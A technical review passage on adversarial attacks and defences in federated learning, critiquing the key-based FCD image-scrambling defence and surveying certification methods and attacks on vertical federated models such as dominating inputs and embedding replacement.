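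A federated server may have no images for certifying the global model. *FedCert* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) has each client certify the model on its own images and report its certified accuracy and the share of its images in each class. The server then weights the clients so that their combined class mix matches the mix expected in use.

Suppose 90% of client A's images are cats and its certified accuracy is 60%, while 30% of client B's images are cats and its certified accuracy is 40%. The rest of their images are dogs. To match an expected equal mix of cats and dogs, the server gives A a weight of one third and B two thirds, which puts the estimated certified accuracy at 46.7%. If A has three times as many images as B and the server weights clients by data volume instead, the estimate is 55%, because cats get too much weight.

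In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, FedCert had smaller errors than weighting by volume. But its estimate is not itself a guarantee, because it assumes that images of the same class are alike across clients, and a dishonest client could report a false figure. Clients must also disclose their class shares, which may be sensitive for a hospital.

### Certificates for other threats

Recent studies of federated learning use similar terms for different guarantees. In *CARVY-FL* (2026), certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy when up to a given number of clients are malicious, not when somebody alters a test image. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) considers a system that averages several clients' answers, and certifies it against corruption of some of those answers.

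*Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues, 2026) certifies resistance to altered inputs under an L∞ limit, without smoothing. Each client sends the server a probability distribution over model weights in a single round, and the server combines these distributions. Certifying each client's model separately would not be enough, because the average of two robust models may not be robust.

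The method divides part of each client's distribution into boxes, each giving a range for every weight. The server averages one box from each client and checks whether every model in the resulting box resists every permitted perturbation. It then adds up the probabilities of the combinations that pass. The total probability that the combinations can cover shrinks quickly as clients join. If the boxes cover 90% of each client's distribution, the combinations for ten clients cover at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

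On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this method certified an average probability of 22.51% to 46.89% that the combined model was safe. Certifying the server's combined distribution directly gave 72.05% to 91.39%, though some of those results used a different combining rule. These figures are probabilities over randomly drawn models, not certified accuracies, so they cannot be compared with the smoothing results.

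## Scrambling images with a secret key

Kumar and colleagues presented Federated Cryptography Defense (FCD) at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024. FCD rearranges the pixels of every image with a secret key, and the model learns to classify the rearranged images. In their tests, FCD lost far less accuracy to M-SimBA than adversarial training or randomised smoothing. But the published attack appears to query the model with images unlike those it was trained to classify, so the test may show little about an attacker who queries the finished system.

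### How FCD works

Before training starts, the server draws a key and sends it to every client. For images h pixels high, the key is a random order of the numbers from 0 to h − 1. FCD then scrambles each image x in two steps:

1. Transpose the image, so that its columns become rows.
2. Put the rows in the order given by the key, in the same way for all colour channels.

In matrix notation, E(x) = P xᵀ, where P is the reordering. Every pixel keeps its value, and the pixels of each original column stay together.

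Each client trains a "teacher" model on its ordinary images and then trains the shared model, the "student", on the scrambled ones. The student minimises

ℓ = cross-entropy + α · Σ_c s_c · log(s_c / t_c)

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for the correct label. In the second term, t_c is the probability the teacher assigns to class c for the ordinary image, and s_c is the probability the student assigns to it for the scrambled version. The term is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ. If the teacher assigns a sign 90% probability of being "speed limit 80" and 9% of being "speed limit 60", the student learns that the two signs look similar, which it could not learn from the label alone. This technique, known as distillation, raised clean accuracy by 1.5 to 3.9 points, and α = 0.5 worked best.

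At test time, the server scrambles each image with the same key before the model classifies it.

### Why this is not homomorphic encryption

Kumar and colleagues call FCD homomorphic encryption. The term normally means encryption that lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. Decrypting the result gives the same answer as calculating with the original numbers. For example, a hospital could send a company an encrypted scan and receive a diagnosis that only the hospital can decrypt.

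FCD applies the same permutation to every image. It leaves all the pixel values readable and the predicted label unencrypted. Someone who obtained a scrambled photograph could try to restore it by placing similar columns next to each other.

Kumar and colleagues justify the term by noting that a computer can add and multiply scrambled data without decrypting it, but this is true of any list of numbers. An image classifier also depends on which pixels are next to each other, and scrambling changes this for many pixels. A model trained on ordinary images therefore gives different answers on scrambled ones, so FCD has to train a new model.

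### Results under M-SimBA

With IID CIFAR-10 data, 40 of 100 clients per round, and every test image attacked, the impact on utility U was 58.53 points without a defence, 46.18 with adversarial training, 65.26 with smoothing, and 13.04 with FCD.

The tables below give all the defended results. Each cell shows U when the attacker altered 30%, 50% and 100% of the test images. The 30% and 50% figures have the same scoring problem as in the undefended results, so the 100% figures are the most useful.

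| Traffic signs | Clients | Adversarial training | Smoothing | FCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, IID | 3 | 0.99 / 1.35 / 1.92 | 0.94 / 0.43 / 1.74 | 0.52 / 0.27 / 0.85 |
| GTSRB, IID | 5 | 1.17 / 1.43 / 3.01 | 1.09 / 1.83 / 2.32 | 0.71 / 1.01 / 1.27 |
| GTSRB, IID | 10 | 2.47 / 4.64 / 7.88 | 1.86 / 4.30 / 5.93 | 0.91 / 3.12 / 4.41 |
| GTSRB, IID | 15 | 8.84 / 9.95 / 11.81 | 3.77 / 5.94 / 7.83 | 2.84 / 4.13 / 5.20 |
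| GTSRB, IID | 25 | 13.03 / 13.47 / 17.12 | 8.93 / 14.48 / 11.30 | 6.62 / 7.92 / 9.02 |
| GTSRB, non-IID | 3 | 0.34 / 0.86 / 1.03 | 0.31 / 0.15 / 0.96 | 0.23 / 0.10 / 0.22 |
| GTSRB, non-IID | 5 | 2.41 / 4.39 / 3.38 | 3.59 / 2.38 / 4.59 | 1.78 / 1.41 / 2.90 |
| GTSRB, non-IID | 10 | 7.74 / 3.76 / 9.72 | 6.79 / 7.29 / 7.39 | 5.82 / 1.81 / 5.52 |
| GTSRB, non-IID | 15 | 7.68 / 8.62 / 11.92 | 7.44 / 10.21 / 13.15 | 0.96 / 6.33 / 9.28 |
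| GTSRB, non-IID | 25 | 14.33 / 15.11 / 18.86 | 17.79 / 23.61 / 24.86 | 8.08 / 9.28 / 11.58 |
| KBTS, IID | 3 | 2.74 / 4.73 / 5.64 | 6.42 / 7.75 / 8.41 | 0.13 / 0.13 / 1.73 |
| KBTS, IID | 5 | 4.03 / 8.96 / 12.24 | 8.63 / 10.37 / 16.35 | 0.63 / 0.73 / 4.23 |
| KBTS, IID | 10 | 16.65 / 17.43 / 17.57 | 36.85 / 38.70 / 46.60 | 0.63 / 1.33 / 6.93 |
| KBTS, IID | 15 | 21.41 / 30.21 / 31.94 | 51.56 / 66.50 / 77.45 | 1.03 / 1.67 / 8.53 |
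| KBTS, IID | 25 | 34.17 / 34.41 / 35.38 | 85.94 / 86.11 / 87.29 | 1.33 / 2.03 / 11.83 |
| KBTS, non-IID | 3 | 1.56 / 2.05 / 6.48 | 9.47 / 11.30 / 17.38 | 0.35 / 0.50 / 1.70 |
| KBTS, non-IID | 5 | 5.49 / 7.02 / 10.87 | 13.13 / 19.64 / 22.77 | 0.53 / 2.40 / 5.24 |
| KBTS, non-IID | 10 | 14.59 / 14.79 / 18.15 | 39.77 / 40.29 / 41.76 | 1.32 / 5.12 / 6.70 |
| KBTS, non-IID | 15 | 17.09 / 21.19 / 23.59 | 57.10 / 58.34 / 60.82 | 1.70 / 6.60 / 9.50 |
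| KBTS, non-IID | 25 | 31.70 / 32.66 / 34.11 | 73.31 / 76.10 / 78.19 | 1.10 / 8.20 / 12.20 |

| Other images | Clients averaged per round | Adversarial training | Smoothing | FCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 40 of 100 | 16.05 / 20.20 / 46.18 | 18.23 / 42.89 / 65.26 | 10.81 / 11.95 / 13.04 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 70 of 100 | 18.93 / 24.67 / 48.10 | 22.37 / 45.41 / 65.44 | 12.94 / 13.04 / 14.02 |
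| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 40 of 100 | 10.47 / 21.11 / 37.49 | 20.22 / 39.87 / 61.45 | 9.82 / 10.80 / 13.84 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 70 of 100 | 11.12 / 22.63 / 40.12 | 24.14 / 41.88 / 63.92 | 11.83 / 12.92 / 14.04 |
| EMNIST, IID | 100 of 10,000 | 9.47 / 19.70 / 36.65 | 27.73 / 38.42 / 56.86 | 10.44 / 12.47 / 12.96 |
| EMNIST, IID | 500 of 10,000 | 17.40 / 27.77 / 47.49 | 36.20 / 47.43 / 72.99 | 12.34 / 15.28 / 15.70 |
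| EMNIST, non-IID | 100 of 10,000 | 10.04 / 17.80 / 40.02 | 25.98 / 38.67 / 61.56 | 9.49 / 11.10 / 12.06 |
| EMNIST, non-IID | 500 of 10,000 | 14.19 / 30.04 / 45.50 | 34.37 / 49.55 / 71.23 | 11.88 / 13.71 / 15.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40 of 100 | 19.21 / 25.09 / 31.90 | 22.43 / 33.51 / 35.18 | 13.55 / 18.80 / 23.16 |

FCD had the lowest U in 85 of the 87 comparisons. Adversarial training did slightly better in the other two, both at a 30% attack share.

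But the baselines were weak. Clients trained on only one adversarial image per batch of 64, whereas Zizzo and colleagues used adversarial images for half of each batch. For smoothing, Kumar and colleagues describe a "one-time addition" of noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. This suggests the model classified a single noisy copy of each image instead of taking a vote over many copies. On KBTS with 25 clients and IID data, smoothing raised U from 48.40 to 87.29, so this version made the model much easier to attack.

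Even these baselines stopped nearly all the damage in some settings. On GTSRB with three clients and IID data, training with one adversarial image per batch cut U from 53.25 to 1.92. The attack was probably weak if such light training could defeat it, so FCD's 0.85 in the same setting is little evidence of robustness.

FCD's U also rises with the number of clients, from 0.85 to 9.02 on IID GTSRB, but as with the undefended models, part of this rise may come from a loss of clean accuracy. Kumar and colleagues again seem to have used the same clean accuracy for every number of clients, since 14 of FCD's 15 values on IID KBTS end in 3.

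### What FCD costs

Clean accuracy was as follows, in percent, with IID data and then non-IID data.

| Dataset | Undefended | Adversarial training | Smoothing | FCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 96.35 / 94.98 | 97.38 / 96.22 | 97.63 / 96.39 | 97.72 / 96.68 |
| KBTS | 98.30 / 97.10 | 97.37 / 96.75 | 97.09 / 96.26 | 97.43 / 96.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.14 / 81.54 | 78.12 / 75.43 | 76.45 / 75.18 | 77.28 / 76.16 |
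| EMNIST | 89.26 / 88.34 | 84.12 / 83.28 | 84.65 / 82.95 | 85.56 / 83.16 |

On IID CIFAR-10, FCD lowered clean accuracy from 82.14% to 77.28%. It raised accuracy on GTSRB, but only with distillation, which the undefended model was trained without. Without distillation, FCD scored 94.88% on IID GTSRB, below the undefended model.

FCD raised running time from about 485 to 565 seconds, and graphics memory from 3.5 to 4.2 GB. Adversarial training took 607 seconds and used 5.1 GB, and smoothing took 510 seconds and used 3.8 GB. Kumar and colleagues do not specify which part of the training they timed. They describe FCD as having no observable overhead, although their figures show 16% more running time.

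### Which images the attack sent to the model

The following argument is reasoning from the published algorithm, because Kumar and colleagues had not released their code by March 2025.

In the published procedure, the attacker alters the test images before FCD scrambles them. M-SimBA adds random noise to an unscrambled image, sends it to the global model, and continues only while the model returns the correct label. But a model defended by FCD has trained on scrambled images and will probably misclassify most unscrambled ones, with or without noise. The attack would then stop at its first check and return an image with one step of untargeted noise. The model would usually classify that image correctly after scrambling, so FCD would appear to have defeated the attack.

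If the model happened to label an unscrambled image correctly, the attack would continue, but it would fit the noise to the wrong arrangement of pixels. Kumar and colleagues may instead have run a transfer test, computing the perturbations on an undefended model and reusing them on the defended one. That would also differ from querying the defended system.

A real outsider would send an ordinary photograph to the deployed system, which would scramble it, classify it and return the probabilities. For this attacker, scrambling is simply the first layer of the model. Two properties of a permutation then matter:

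E(x + δ) = E(x) + E(δ) and ‖E(δ)‖ = ‖δ‖

If a perturbation of the scrambled image fools the model, a perturbation of the same size in L2, L∞ or any other pixel norm fools the system when the attacker adds it to the ordinary photograph. Training on scrambled images might produce a more robust model, but scrambling itself doesn't block any perturbation.

The pixel version of SimBA tries single pixels in random order, so it doesn't matter where scrambling moves each pixel. SimBA can use any orthonormal set of directions, as Guo and colleagues note, and reordering the pixels turns one such set into another. Scrambling also doesn't affect the random noise in M-SimBA if each value is drawn independently from the same distribution, because reordered noise is just as likely as the original. Attacks that use broad waves or solid squares could need more queries, since scrambling breaks up these shapes.

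Kumar and colleagues compare the wrong images in their formal argument for robustness. They assume that scrambled images are at least a distance ζ from unscrambled attacked images. But the system scrambles the attacked image too, so the relevant distance is between the two scrambled versions, and this is still at most the attacker's limit µ.

### A four-pixel example

The linear model from the SimBA example can show both kinds of query. The photograph has two rows of two grey pixels, with 0.6 and 0.2 in the top row and 0.4 and 0.6 in the bottom row. FCD transposes it and then swaps the rows, which gives 0.2 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.6 and 0.4 in the bottom row.

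The model was trained on scrambled images. It calculates a score by multiplying the top two values by −2 and 3 and the bottom two by 1 and 0.5, adding the results and subtracting 1.2. The scrambled photograph's score is 1.0, so the model gives the true class a probability of 73.1%.

If the attacker sends the unscrambled photograph to the model, the score is −1.1 and the true class has a probability of 25.0%. The model is already wrong, so the attack stops and the attacker learns nothing.

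If the attacker queries the whole system instead, SimBA with a step of 0.2 keeps these changes:

| Pixel in the photograph | Position after scrambling | Weight there | Change kept | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Bottom left | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Top right | Top left | −2 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
| Bottom left | Bottom right | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Bottom right | Top right | 3 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

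The label changes after seven trial queries with an L2 change of 0.4, exactly as it did without scrambling, and the attacker never needs the key. Rerunning M-SimBA with every query passing through the scrambling step would show whether this also holds for the real models.

### Earlier defences with secret keys

Experiments on centrally trained models support this argument. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, divided images into small blocks and used a key to shuffle the values inside each block. Much like Kumar and colleagues, they reasoned that an attacker can't compute useful gradients without the key. They also tested query attacks, but the attacker scrambled images with a guessed key and never saw the model's outputs for images scrambled with the correct key.

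The same researchers corrected this later that year in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020), which let the attacker see answers produced with the correct key. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 with 4×4 blocks and an L∞ limit of 8/255. SPSA and NATTACK are query attacks that use a model's probabilities.

| Attack | Answers under a guessed key | Answers under the correct key |
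|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 3.00% | 99.71% |
| NATTACK | 0.20% | 99.90% |
| Square Attack | Not tested | 98.86% |

NATTACK had only a fifth as many iterations in the second test. An older defence that shuffled the pixels of the whole image did no better. Square Attack succeeded against it on 98.80% of images, even though shuffling breaks up the attack's squares.

These models used different arrangements from FCD, which moves whole columns, so the success rates may not carry over exactly. Still, they show that a defence that looks nearly perfect when queries bypass the correct key can fail almost completely when queries pass through it.

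### Who has the key

Kumar and colleagues assume that their attacker, who sits at the central server, cannot obtain the key. But the server creates the key, so its operator has it.

Every client also has the key, because clients scramble their own training images. In the EMNIST experiment, there are 10,000 copies of it. A client that can read both the key and the model's weights can run PGD through the scrambling step, whose gradient is easy to compute exactly. FCD therefore offers no protection from the insiders that Kim and colleagues studied unless software hides the key or the weights from them.

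The same problem affects FCD's other purpose, which is to stop a curious server from reconstructing clients' images. The reconstructions in the published examples look scrambled, but a server with the key could put the columns back in order.

### Teachers that seem too accurate

The teachers' reported accuracy is hard to explain. Each of the 10,000 EMNIST clients has about 54 training images, too few to cover all 62 classes. Yet Kumar and colleagues report that teachers trained on these images averaged 93.50% on the global test set, above the 89.26% of the undefended federated model.

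The CIFAR-10 figures are just as surprising. A client has 480 images, and its teacher reportedly reached 94.37%. AprilPyone and Kiya trained the same type of network, ResNet18, on all 50,000 training images and reached 95.45%.

The teachers may have been trained on much more data than the paper describes, or the published accuracies may be wrong. Part of FCD's clean accuracy comes from distillation, so teachers trained on 54 images might not help the students as much.

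### Several keys, changed often

Kumar and colleagues discuss two attacks adapted to FCD. In one, the attacker guesses the key, attacks a scrambled image and reverses the scrambling. In the other, the attacker averages gradients over many guessed keys. The researchers propose scrambling each image several times with different keys, which would make guessing harder, and leave the tests to future work.

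Beyond two keys, this adds nothing. Because FCD transposes the image each time, a second round puts the rows in a new order as well as the columns:

E₂(E₁(x)) = P₂ (P₁ xᵀ)ᵀ = P₂ x P₁ᵀ

A third round gives P₃P₁ xᵀ P₂ᵀ. Two successive reorderings are equivalent to a single one, so any number of keys has the same effect as one reordering of the rows and one of the columns.

Guessing the key is already impractical when there is only one, since 32 columns can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) counted the possible keys for block shuffling in the same way and tested that defense against randomly guessed keys. But an attacker who queries the system does not need to guess, however many keys there are.

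They also suggest changing the key and the scrambling procedure periodically. This would help after a leak, and perturbations prepared for the old model might work less well on the new one. But a model works only on images scrambled the same way as its training images, so all the clients have to do more training each time the key changes. Training took 200 to 500 rounds in the experiments. A query attack could also start again as soon as the new model was deployed.

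### Attacks on the weights without the key

Secret keys have also failed against attackers who have the model's weights but cannot query it with the correct key. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, bypassed the unknown transformation:

1. Keep the defended classifier's weights fixed.
2. Put a small trainable network in front of it, in place of the secret transformation.
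3. Train this network on ordinary labelled images until the classifier recognises them.
4. Run PGD through both networks and send the resulting images to the real system.

The small network only has to turn ordinary images into a form the classifier can use, which it can do without recovering the key. Against block shuffling, the attack lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 96.98% to zero at an L∞ limit of 8/255. Earlier attacks under an L2 limit had left accuracy at 69%. Nobody appears to have tried the bypass on FCD, but FCD's scrambling is also a fixed permutation, so there is little reason to expect it to resist the attack better.

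Rusu and colleagues' own keyed defence held up better. It fits a small neural network to each image, starting from random numbers generated by a secret key, and classifies the network's internal values. Its accuracy was 81.91% against perturbations transferred from an ordinary model and 35.32% against the bypass. They do not claim that the defence is robust.

*DRIFT* (2025) notes that many defences that transform the input fail once the attacker adapts to them. If a transformation has no usable gradient, the attacker can substitute a simple approximation. If it is random, the attacker can average over many runs. FCD is easier to attack than either kind once the key is known, because it is neither random nor hard to differentiate.

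### Combining models with different keys

To stop query attacks, AprilPyone and Kiya trained nine models with different keys. One model supplied the probabilities that users see, and all nine voted on the label. Attack success rates fell to 8.90% for SPSA, 1.73% for NATTACK and 0.82% for Square Attack, with a clean accuracy of 95.56%. But these attacks relied on probabilities from a model that had only one of the nine votes. The experiments did not include a label-only attack, which could use the result of the vote instead.

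Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, used four keyed models and averaged the outputs of a random subset for each query. The figures show accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

| Model | Clean | Gradient attack without the key | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.03% | 0.00% | 0.85% |
| One keyed model | 97.69% | 93.78% | 0.43% |
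| Four keyed models, fixed average | 98.27% | 98.24% | 1.54% |
| Four keyed models, random selection | 98.20% | 98.22% | 76.50% |

Adding keys did almost nothing against Square Attack until the system chose at random which models to average, so the randomness provided the protection. This randomness may be easy to remove, because the system averages either three or all four models, which gives only five possible answers for each image. An attacker could send each image several times and average the results, which the standard version of Square Attack does not do.

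An earlier study of the same idea, *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples Using a Random Ensemble* (2023), found that gradient attacks failed if the attacker knew at most one of the four keys. A federated version could use this by giving each client a single key, but each model would then learn from only some of the clients' data.

Researchers continue to propose defences based on a fixed secret. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests a detector of adversarial images against an attacker who knows everything except a secret string of bits. The attacker averages over plausible strings instead. Assuming that the string stays secret is reasonable for a company that keeps the detector on its own server. In a federated system, the assumption would hold only if the clients could train without the secret.

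## Models whose input features are split between organisations

In the experiments so far, every client held complete examples, such as whole photographs with their labels. In vertical federated learning, organisations hold different facts about the same people. For example, a bank that wants to predict which loan applicants will repay knows their incomes and debts. A large shop knows what they buy and how often they pay late, but neither organisation wants to hand over its records.

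The two companies first identify the customers they share. Each then trains a local model that turns its own facts about a customer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The shop sends its embedding to the bank, whose "top model" combines both embeddings into a prediction. During training, the bank sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to the shop's embedding, and the shop uses it to improve its local model. In some systems, a separate coordinator combines the embeddings.

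The bank also needs an embedding from the shop for every new applicant, so a malicious shop can train honestly and falsify its part of the input later. The shop doesn't have the complete model to run PGD on, and it never sees the bank's records.

### Inputs that decide the joint answer

An ordinary adversarial input is made for one applicant. In *ADI*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) instead looked for "adversarial dominating inputs", feature values that let one party determine the model's output whatever the other party supplies.

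Suppose the joint model adds a score from the bank to a score from the shop and approves the loan if the total is above zero. The bank's score lies between −3 and 3 for 95% of applicants. If the shop submits features that score 3.5, at least 95% of applicants get a loan, and the bank's records rarely affect the decision. If the shop's score can reach only 2, the model still rejects an applicant whose bank score is −2.5.

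For a model F, an attacker's input x_A and a target label, the test is

r(x_A) = the share of the other party's test inputs x_B for which F(x_A, x_B) = target

The input counts as dominating if r is at least 95%, or 99% under a stricter version.

The attacker may also want money, since some systems pay each party according to how much its data contribute to a prediction. On one dataset, dominating inputs raised the attacker's estimated share of the payment from 49% to 86%.

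To find a dominating input, the attacker starts from a normal input and uses a small sample of the other party's inputs (20 in the main experiments). For each sampled input in turn, the attacker changes x_A to make the target label more likely and the output less sensitive to x_B. In the white-box version, the attacker can compute gradients through the other party's model. In the black-box version, accomplices who are customers of both companies submit slightly different records to the bank, and the attacker estimates the gradients from the changes in the joint predictions.

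The table shows the share of the attacker's test inputs that Pang and colleagues could make dominating at the 95% threshold. In the task of answering questions about images, an image counted as dominating only if it determined the answer to all of its questions.

| Dataset | Attacker's part / other part | Unaltered inputs that dominate | White-box, limited changes | Black-box, limited changes | Black-box, no limit |
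|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | Image features / text features | 0% | 42.8% | 40.0% | 45.2% |
| Credit | 13 / 10 customer features | 25.0% | 87.6% | 54.1% | 99.0% |
| Vehicle | 9 / 9 features | 0.9% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| MNIST | Left / right half of a digit | 0.9% | 34.5% | 33.9% | 78.8% |
| Questions about images | Image / question | 0.8% | 14.2% | 10.9% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Left / right half of a photograph | 2.6% | 98.9% | 91.3% | 97.7% |

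On Credit, the dataset closest to the bank example, a quarter of honest inputs already dominated, and so did 52.7% of inputs drawn at random from the normal range of the attacker's features. The limited black-box attack, at 54.1%, was therefore hardly better than random values. On the other datasets, random inputs dominated at most 10.5% of the time, so the attack made a real difference.

The attack still worked, though usually less well, when the attacker knew only the range of the other party's features and made up the 20 sample inputs. Its success rate fell from 33.9% to 15.5% on MNIST and from 91.3% to 69.3% on CIFAR-10.

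The way features are divided strongly affects how easily one party can dominate the prediction. When a party held 14 of the 28 columns of an MNIST image, fewer than 1% of its unaltered inputs dominated, compared with 72.4% when it held 19. So if a bank relies on one partner for most of its information, that partner's inputs may dominate even without an attack. Adding parties weakened the attack, since each then held fewer features. When changes to the inputs were limited, white-box success on MNIST fell from 34.5% with two parties to 3.2% with five, though on CIFAR-10 it was still 49.3% with five.

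### Limits on features instead of pixels

A limit on pixel changes is meant to keep a picture looking the same to a person. Such a limit makes little sense for a customer record. One more missed payment may matter far more than a hundred extra pounds of spending, but a single L∞ limit applies the same bound to both. The bank also can't compare an altered record with the original, because only the shop has the original.

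The altered record must instead be plausible. Each value must be possible, so the number of purchases cannot be negative. The values must also be consistent with each other. For example, a 20-year-old cannot have been a customer for 25 years.

Pang and colleagues limit the change in each feature to that feature's variance in the attacker's normal data. Variance is in squared units, so the limit depends on the units in which the shop records its data. If yearly spending has a standard deviation of £500, its variance is 250,000 when recorded in pounds, which would allow a change of £250,000. Recording the same spending in thousands of pounds gives a variance of 0.25, which would allow a change of only £250. Rescaling every feature to a standard deviation of 1 beforehand avoids this problem, because the attacker may then change each feature by one standard deviation.

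The limit also applies to each feature separately, so it does not rule out impossible combinations of values. Still, a classifier trained to tell the altered inputs from normal ones scored only 0.54, where guessing would score 0.5.

Other attacks change the embedding directly. They keep it close to the original or within the normal range, but there may be no real customer whose features would produce it. The bank can't check whether there is one without seeing the shop's records.

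### Choosing which parties to corrupt

If ten companies supply a model's features, an attacker who can corrupt only two must choose among 45 pairs. In *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each pair of companies is a machine, and the payout is the attack's success rate on a batch of inputs.

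Their attacker is an outsider who intercepts messages between the parties and the server, and who may alter two parties' embeddings and send up to 2,000 queries per input. By default, each number in an embedding may change by at most 30% of the gap between the largest and smallest values. If the values run from −1 to 4, the limit is 1.5. The attacker uses the returned probabilities to estimate a gradient, much as query attacks on images do.

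Thompson sampling is a standard way to choose the pair. For each pair, the attacker draws a random number centred on the pair's average success so far, then attacks the pair with the highest draw. Draws vary widely for pairs with few trials, so the attacker keeps exploring those pairs.

Yao and colleagues add a filter to Thompson sampling. After a warm-up period, the attacker takes the best success rate seen so far at each trial of a pair and averages these values. If this average is 40% for one pair while the leading pair succeeds 60% of the time on average, the attacker sets the first pair aside. Yao and colleagues prove that the expected number of trials spent on a clearly inferior pair then stays bounded however long the attack runs, whereas with ordinary Thompson sampling it grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

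Across six datasets of tables, images and film reviews, the attack succeeded on 38–99% of inputs when it aimed for a particular label and on 41–99% when any other label counted as success. The choice of parties made a large difference, and the filtered method found the best pair faster than ordinary Thompson sampling, but it could settle on the wrong pair if the warm-up was too short.

The attacker is allowed many queries. In one run on Fashion-MNIST, the method took about 140 rounds to settle on the best of 21 possible pairs. Each round used 128 images, so at 2,000 queries per image the attacker could have sent up to 36 million queries by then. The system allows repeated queries in case messages get lost, but a bank has little reason to accept 2,000 requests about one applicant. Authenticated encryption should also stop an outsider from altering messages unnoticed, though it would not stop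 a dishonest company.

### Defences and their cost

Pang and colleagues tried adversarial training against ordinary adversarial inputs. The table shows accuracy on unaltered data and the success of the white-box attack with limited changes, before and after this training.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success, 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 77.35% → 73.13% | 42.8% → 34.9% |
| Credit | 0.745 → 0.735 (area under the ROC curve) | 87.6% → 96.0% |
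| Vehicle | 84.00% → 84.00% | 87.9% → 89.6% |
| MNIST | 97.78% → 97.93% | 34.5% → 33.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.55% → 85.97% | 98.9% → 97.9% |

The training reduced accuracy only slightly but gave almost no protection. It teaches the model to resist small changes to particular inputs, but it doesn't teach the model to give enough weight to each party's features.

Further training on the dominating inputs appeared to work better. It stopped 64% of the known ones on MNIST and 94% on CIFAR-10, and changed clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Pang and colleagues did not measure how easily an attacker could find new dominating inputs, and they warn that strengthening the honest party's influence could let that party dominate if it later turns dishonest.

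One detector for dominating inputs groups the attacker's embeddings into clusters. On a test set in which half the inputs were dominating, it was right 60–85% of the time at the 95% threshold. It needs known examples of both dominating and ordinary inputs, which a bank may not have.

A bank that runs the top model could check more directly by keeping the shop's embedding fixed, replacing its own records with those of 20 other applicants, and seeing whether the answer ever changes. This needs no further data from the shop. On a dataset like Credit, it would raise many false alarms, because unmanipulated inputs often dominate there too. Pang and colleagues did not test this check.

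Yao and colleagues tested three defences on Fashion-MNIST: randomised smoothing of the embeddings, randomly switching off parts of the top model during training, and an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct normal embeddings). When changes were limited to 10% of the embedding's range, the first two barely reduced the success of untargeted attacks, while the autoencoder reduced it by 35–72%. They report only attack success for the defended models, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

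### Newer attacks and random audits

Earlier attacks often assumed that the attacker could see the model's probabilities or other parties' test data. *VTarbel* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions and requires altered features to stay within valid ranges and pass the defender's anomaly detector. On one image network, its attack made the model predict the attacker's chosen label 90.39% of the time, compared with at most 49.62% for four earlier attacks. The privacy defences tested reduced the attack's success substantially only when they also destroyed most of the model's accuracy.

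Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Trigger Essential?*, describe a "backdoor" that involves no tampering during training, so it is an evasion attack in the sense used here. The attacker records its own embeddings during training and works out which ones belong to the target class, using a few labelled examples. At prediction time, it sends a strengthened version of a typical target-class embedding in place of the real one.

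The attack still worked well with 32 parties supplying features, whereas the attack by Pang and colleagues became weaker as the number of parties grew. One likely reason is that this attacker replaces and amplifies the whole embedding, so the new embedding doesn't have to stay close to the original. Eight existing defences had little effect, and a new defence aimed at the prediction stage performed poorly on complex datasets.

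*On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack and a way to audit for it. The attacker prepares one fixed change to its data and one to its local model, then uses them for every input. When preparing these changes, the attacker penalises distance between the resulting embeddings and the true ones. When the attacker altered every input, accuracy fell by 34.5 percentage points on average over four datasets. On card-fraud data, it fell from 97.97% to 48.64%. Three existing detectors found only 29% of the altered inputs on average.

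In the audit, the bank secretly picks some customers and has a secure enclave on the shop's computer help recompute their embeddings. The enclave first checks that the shop's data and model match earlier fingerprints. If the shop alters a share K of its answers and the bank checks m of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − K)ᵐ

With 52 checks and 10% of answers altered, the chance of detection is 99.6%. Huang and colleagues report a 99.99% chance once the altered share exceeds 5.4%, but 5.4% is an average of thresholds ranging from 0.01% on card-fraud data to 11.2% on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, the formula gives only about a 99.8% chance at an altered share of 11.2%, and the share must reach about 16% for a 99.99% chance.

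The audit lowered accuracy by 0.51% on average and added 0.56% to the system's overhead. It requires a coordinator that does not collude with either side, and it cannot detect records that were already false when the enclave fingerprinted them.

The bank's checking is also much better at catching mass sabotage than a single fraud. If the shop falsifies one applicant's data, the chance of detection equals the share of answers the bank checks. At the checking rates that added no delay, that chance was 39.6% for the card-fraud model but only 0.35% for the CIFAR-10 model.
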